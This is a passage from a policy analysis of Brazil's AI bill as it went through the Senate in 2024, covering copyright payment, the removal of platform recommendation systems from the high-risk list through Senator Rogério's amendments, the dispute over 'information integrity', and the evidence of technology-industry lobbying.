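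Copyright payment could matter more to data-centre investors than the bill's risk classes. Companies can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so they would have a reason to train abroad if Brazil charged for the use of protected works only when training took place in Brazil. Charging for any model sold in Brazil, wherever it was trained, would remove much of that advantage but would be harder to enforce. If the copyright rules led developers to train elsewhere, tax relief for data centres could achieve less than its supporters hope, although data centres that mainly run finished models would be less affected.

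Rogério did not use this argument in December. He preferred an urgent change to the copyright law, which could have required AI companies to make the same payments under a different statute.

### Regulation as support for innovation

Bioni and colleagues argue that regulation and innovation are compatible, because clear rules, combined with public support for research, direct companies towards responsible innovation and give them legal certainty. Data Privacy Brasil, which Bioni founded, had taken a similar position before the Senate vote in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). It backed Gomes's text of 28 November as an attempt to balance innovation and rights, though it regretted the loss of protections for workers.

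Their main Brazilian example is Pix, the instant payment system that the central bank launched in 2020. They say it grew out of a strong regulatory environment and cooperation between the central bank and financial institutions, and that the bill takes the same approach through co-regulation and sandboxes. Pix shows that a Brazilian regulator can help a new technology succeed, but the central bank built and runs the system itself and required the largest banks to join. The AI bill would mostly impose duties on private companies and would not create a comparable public service, so the success of Pix is little evidence of whether impact assessments help or hurt a startup.

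On 18 June 2024, Gomes had used Pix to make a different point, that people exaggerate the dangers of new things. He recalled predictions that Pix would ruin everyone, and an old cartoon by gas-lighting suppliers that showed electricity killing about 20 people around a single pole. His argument applies to exaggerated fears of AI as much as to exaggerated fears of regulation.

Bioni and his co-authors also cite more general evidence. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that technology brings broad prosperity only with suitable institutions and rights, and the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi has warned that rigid rules may be making Europe less competitive. Acemoglu's argument supports having some regulation but cannot show how much paperwork a small developer should do. Draghi's warning helps their case only if the Brazilian bill is much more flexible than the EU Act, which will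 depend on the rules regulators write.

They are more convincing on proportionality. The bill would require an impact assessment for a system that decides who receives social assistance, but not for one that controls irrigation on a farm. They also admit that the bill needs more practical support for innovation, and ask the Chamber to add shared training data, funding for data licences and digital literacy, and support for open systems. Such help could offset some of a startup's compliance costs if Congress funded it.

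## The removal of internet platforms from the high-risk list

Until 3 December 2024, article 14 of the bill classed as high-risk the systems that internet platforms use to choose what people see. Gomes then deleted that item, partly at Rogério's request. Two days later he accepted another of Rogério's amendments, which makes it harder for regulators to put the item back. These were Rogério's clearest successes on the bill, and critics saw the influence of large technology companies in them.

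### What the item covered

The item covered automated systems that select, recommend or distribute content at large scale. Data Privacy Brasil described it as a rule on algorithms that hold people's attention and time and whose recommendations can harm them. In practice, it would have applied to the algorithms of companies such as YouTube, X, TikTok and Meta, according to *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024) by Núcleo, a Brazilian news site that covers technology. A few days earlier, Núcleo had written that the draft treated all AI applications on the internet as high-risk. This overstated the item's scope, which would not have included a bookshop's customer-service chatbot.

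The high-risk rules would have required a company like TikTok to document how its feed ranks videos, test the feed for discriminatory bias, arrange human oversight and assess the feed's effects on users' rights. A user whose videos the feed had stopped recommending might have been able to ask for an explanation or a human review. Classifying the feed as high-risk would not have banned it or required TikTok to delete particular posts. But a regulator who reviews a platform's risk assessment can press the platform to show less of some kinds of content, so the opposition's worry about speech had some basis.

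The EU AI Act does not list recommendation systems as high-risk either. In 2023, the European Parliament wanted to add those used by the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out. The EU already had the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks from their recommendation systems. Brazil had no equivalent. Its closest attempt, the Fake News Bill (PL 2630 of 2020), ended in 2024 when the Chamber's then president declared it dead, as Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) recounts. Rogério's side brought this part of the AI bill closer to the EU law, but left platforms with fewer duties in Brazil than in Europe.

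### Amendments 153 and 157

Rogério filed both amendments on 2 December. Number 153 made four requests. It would have:

- removed the platform item from article 14;
- stopped regulators from using risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process or political pluralism as a reason to add new high-risk uses (article 15);
- deleted article 31, which required developers to look for foreseeable risks before selling a system and to reduce them;
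- deleted article 47, which made the ANPD the regulator for activities that have no other.

Gomes granted only the first in his written opinion of 3 December, *Complementação de voto*. He called the platform item too generic and thought its imprecision could hurt important sectors. But he defended the criterion in article 15, saying that the United Nations and UNESCO had discussed information integrity at length and the G20's leaders had just mentioned it in their declaration. He also rejected number 157.

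The committee was due to vote that day, but senators from the opposition and the government objected to two points in the report. Gomes gave both sides 48 hours to respond, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*. When the committee met again on 5 December, he had dropped the criterion and article 31 and accepted amendment 157. He cited freedom of expression, which he had also cited two days earlier to defend the criterion. He kept article 47 but made its wording clearer.

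Rogério (2024), in *Emenda Nº 00157 (ao PL 2338/2023)*, proposed that only specific legislation could regulate the circulation of online content where this may affect free expression. His text expressly included the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. He argued that restrictions on speech must come from a statute, not regulators' rules. Gomes put the proposal into the bill as article 77.

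The two amendments reinforce each other. Amendment 153 removed the platform item from the high-risk list, but because the list is open, regulators could have restored the item by regulation. Article 77 probably prevents this. Its wider reach is uncertain because many rules "may affect" free expression. A company could cite it against other duties in the bill, and courts would have to decide whether the AI law itself counts as specific legislation.

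Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas also asked for platforms to be taken off the list, filing amendments 165 and 183 on the same day as Rogério. Gomes credited all three senators and rejected two proposals to keep or reword the item, one from Jesus himself and one from Humberto Costa. If the item was too generic, narrower wording was the obvious remedy, and Gomes did not explain why it would have failed.

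He also rejected amendment 189, from the Workers' Party senator Rogério Carvalho, which would have added large-scale systems that promote content to children to the high-risk list. He argued that the bill already banned systems made to produce child sexual abuse material. This is a weak answer, since that ban would not cover a feed that keeps showing a 12-year-old videos about self-harm.

Randolfe Rodrigues's planned challenge to amendments 153 and 157 never came to a vote. According to the Senado Federal's official history, the parties withdrew on 10 December all their requests for separate votes, and both amendments stayed in the bill. Rogério was not among the four senators who registered votes against the bill that day.

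### The argument over information integrity

Rogério objected to "information integrity" because nobody could say who would judge it. On 5 December he read out a clause on the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information and asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable. He said these were reasonable technical concerns but left room for every kind of interpretation when applied to content. He feared a "ministry of truth", and said the government had already gone some way towards creating one. The Supreme Court was then considering whether to make platforms more liable for what users post, and Rogério argued that only elected representatives could legitimately set such rules. The court widened that liability in June 2025.

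The concept is vague, and some of the bill's defenders agree. Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, told Núcleo that even specialists have no uniform understanding of it. The bill defines it as the result of an information ecosystem that provides reliable, diverse and accurate knowledge in time to promote free expression. A company would struggle to work out from this definition what it had to do, and a regulator could interpret it broadly.

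Supporters replied that the term concerned the quality of AI systems, not the policing of posts. Costa gave the example of someone who asks a chatbot for an article and receives false information. He argued that whoever produced the text is at fault, regardless of who spreads it afterwards, and that a paying customer deserves something accurate. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders likewise told Núcleo that the principle should not be used to make platforms moderate individual posts. Costa's example is a good reason to put duties on chatbots, but it does not address Rogério's concern about feeds, where the AI ranks what other people have written.

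The clause Rogério had read out survived, although he told the committee it was gone. Brasil de Fato, republishing a report by the public news agency Agência Brasil, quoted the same wording among the foundations for AI in the approved text. Randolfe relied on the clause's survival when he defended the deal, saying that Gomes had removed a "somewhat confusing" provision to build unity and that this did not harm the principle. Rogério was also content. He told the agency that his concern had been freedom of expression and that the text had improved from his point of view.

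Both sides could claim success because the bill kept the founding principle but lost the duties in Article 31. The principle may guide a judge interpreting the law, but it does not require developers to do anything. Article 31 covered much more than information. It also required developers to look for risks to fundamental rights and the environment, and Rogério's argument about speech was no reason to drop that requirement. André Fernandes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede thought the deal had weakened the bill, though perhaps with little effect because the principle remained.

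The term also survives in article 42, on reporting serious incidents. Rogério's amendment 154 sought to remove serious violations of information integrity, free expression and the democratic process from that article. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Gomes refused because the article deals only with reporting. The compromise therefore kept this reporting rule as well as the principle that Randolfe was defending.

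Reporters Without Borders, by contrast, called the technology companies' interference "concerning". It blamed pressure from them and from far-right parties for taking moderation and recommendation systems out of the law's scope and leaving the subject to possible future legislation. After the Fake News Bill failed, such legislation might easily never have passed, but in September 2025 Brazil enacted a law protecting children online, so specific legislation on platforms is possible. The rapporteur of that law in the Chamber, Jadyel Alencar, had accepted suggestions from Google and Meta that weakened or removed some of the platforms' duties, according to Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers' Positions on AI Rules* (2026).

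### What industry asked for

The companies kept a lower profile than they had over the Fake News Bill, when Google campaigned on its own Brazilian homepage. *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* (Martins, 2025) found that their arguments now came from sympathetic senators and from expert witnesses with links to organisations the companies fund. Some of this happened openly, as at a public hearing on self-regulation in September 2024, where the committee heard a vice-president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington trade association, and a lawyer from the CNI.

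The CNI and the technology companies wanted a closed list, so that regulators could act only on risks the law named. Two researchers wrote in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato that the CNI also sought to remove protections for workers, while platforms and Bolsonaro's supporters focused on the duties concerning recommended content. ABES, the software companies' association, signed an open letter with 13 other groups, including associations of startups and data centres. They warned that paying for content and disclosing training data could make training AI in Brazil unfeasible, according to BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*.

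| Request | Rogério's amendment | Industry's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take platforms' content systems off the high-risk list | 153 | Platforms opposed duties on recommended content | Accepted |
| Drop information integrity as a reason to add high-risk uses | 153 | Technology companies wanted fewer references to it | Accepted, but the principle stayed |
| Leave online content to specific legislation | 157 | Fits the platforms' opposition to content duties | Accepted as article 77 |
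| Close the high-risk list | None in December | CNI and technology companies in favour | Rejected |
| Take copyright out of the bill | 151 | ABES and 13 other associations opposed payment and disclosure | Accepted in part; payment stayed |
| Delete the guidelines on protecting workers | 152 | CNI wanted fewer protections | Rejected, but Gomes had cut most of the rules in November |

On 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil named three changes that powerful parts of industry were seeking: deleting the copyright chapter, exempting more development work and removing the platform item. Rogério had filed an amendment on each subject, but his reasons were not always the companies' reasons. On copyright, he wanted to protect authors through a separate law, which a company hoping to avoid payment would be unlikely to want. He had also been complaining since July that the bill dealt too much with social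 networks and disinformation. He could have sought to remove the platform item because he distrusted the state's power over speech, while platforms wanted fewer duties, without either having persuaded the other.

In July, Viana said the committee had met nine of one confederation's ten points. He did not name the CNI, though Izalci had just cited it. Viana spoke almost five months before Rogério filed amendments 153 and 157, so those amendments cannot have led to the nine concessions.

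By 5 December the CNI had indicated its "convergence" with the text, according to Gomes, who thanked it along with the banking federation Febraban and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. That he thanked both industry and digital rights groups suggests a compromise more than a victory for either. The development ministry confirmed to Núcleo that the CNI had not won everything, and ABES was still asking for changes. But Idec, a consumer organisation, thought each new version removed more rights while the large technology companies' support for the text grew.

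### The evidence of lobbying

The best documentary evidence of shared drafting comes from two other senators' amendments. Oliveira, in *Emenda Nº 00022 (ao PL 2338/2023)*, and Jesus, in *Emenda Nº 00034 (ao PL 2338/2023)*, proposed the same change to impact assessments within a day of each other in June 2024. Their justifications match paragraph for paragraph and contain the same grammatical mistake ("Tratam-se de" for "Trata-se de"), though Jesus added a closing sentence asking colleagues for support. Either one office copied the other or both used a text from elsewhere. The documents do not show whether a company or someone else wrote the original text.

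Rogério's link to this kind of coordination is weaker. Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records that on 28 November Gomes partly accepted Rogério's amendment 78 together with Oliveira's amendment 94, and used both to revise the law's exemptions for private use and for research. Rogério and Oliveira may have read the same industry brief, talked to each other, or reached the same view separately.

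In March 2024 a delegation that included senators travelled to Washington and met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Martins reports that two of the senators later filed dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some identically worded. She does not name Rogério. Senator Chico Rodrigues told the committee in December that he had gone to Pittsburgh and Washington for talks on AI with Pontes, Sergio Moro, Esperidião Amin and Jorge Seif. He gave no date, so it is unclear whether this was the same trip, but he did not list Rogério either.

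Núcleo's *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024) cites anonymous sources who accused Rogério himself of being a spokesperson for big tech on the committee. They had taken part in the revision or witnessed it, so they may well know what happened, but outsiders can't check their account or what they stood to gain from giving it. The article includes no reply from Rogério.

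Núcleo also wrote that amendment 157 "may have influenced" several revisions that helped AI companies. It based this on the opinion of 3 December, in which Gomes rejected 157 but said he had considered it when improving the articles on risk. But he said this of four amendments together, and the other three came from Jesus and Izalci. He named 153, 165 and 183 in connection with the removal of platforms. There is therefore better evidence that Rogério changed the bill than Núcleo's first article suggested, but it concerns a different amendment and does not show who drafted it.

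Sources in the Senate told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting amendments for senators. In an interview with Agência Pública that dealt mostly with the Fake News Bill, Zanatta also said that lobbyists in Brazil prepare texts for legislators' aides to present. The same investigation identified 75 people working in government relations for 15 technology companies, two-thirds of whom had previously worked in government. These accounts make it plausible that a company drafted some of the 198 amendments, but none of them identifies any of Rogério's amendments as company-drafted.

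Reporters have learned more about lobbying in the Chamber because it releases its visitor records. Aos Fatos counted at least 83 visits by lobbyists from six technology companies between May and October 2025, while deputies were examining the bill. Deputy Vitor Lippi received an OpenAI representative on the day he argued for lenient rules. He said the meeting came after the hearing and had not influenced him, and a visit alone proves little about influence.

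The Senate refused to give Núcleo the names of outside visitors for 3 to 5 December 2024, the days when Gomes changed his mind about amendment 157. Its security department said the data protection law covered the names. They would show who had access to the final meetings, but only drafts or correspondence could show whether a company wrote the text Rogério signed.
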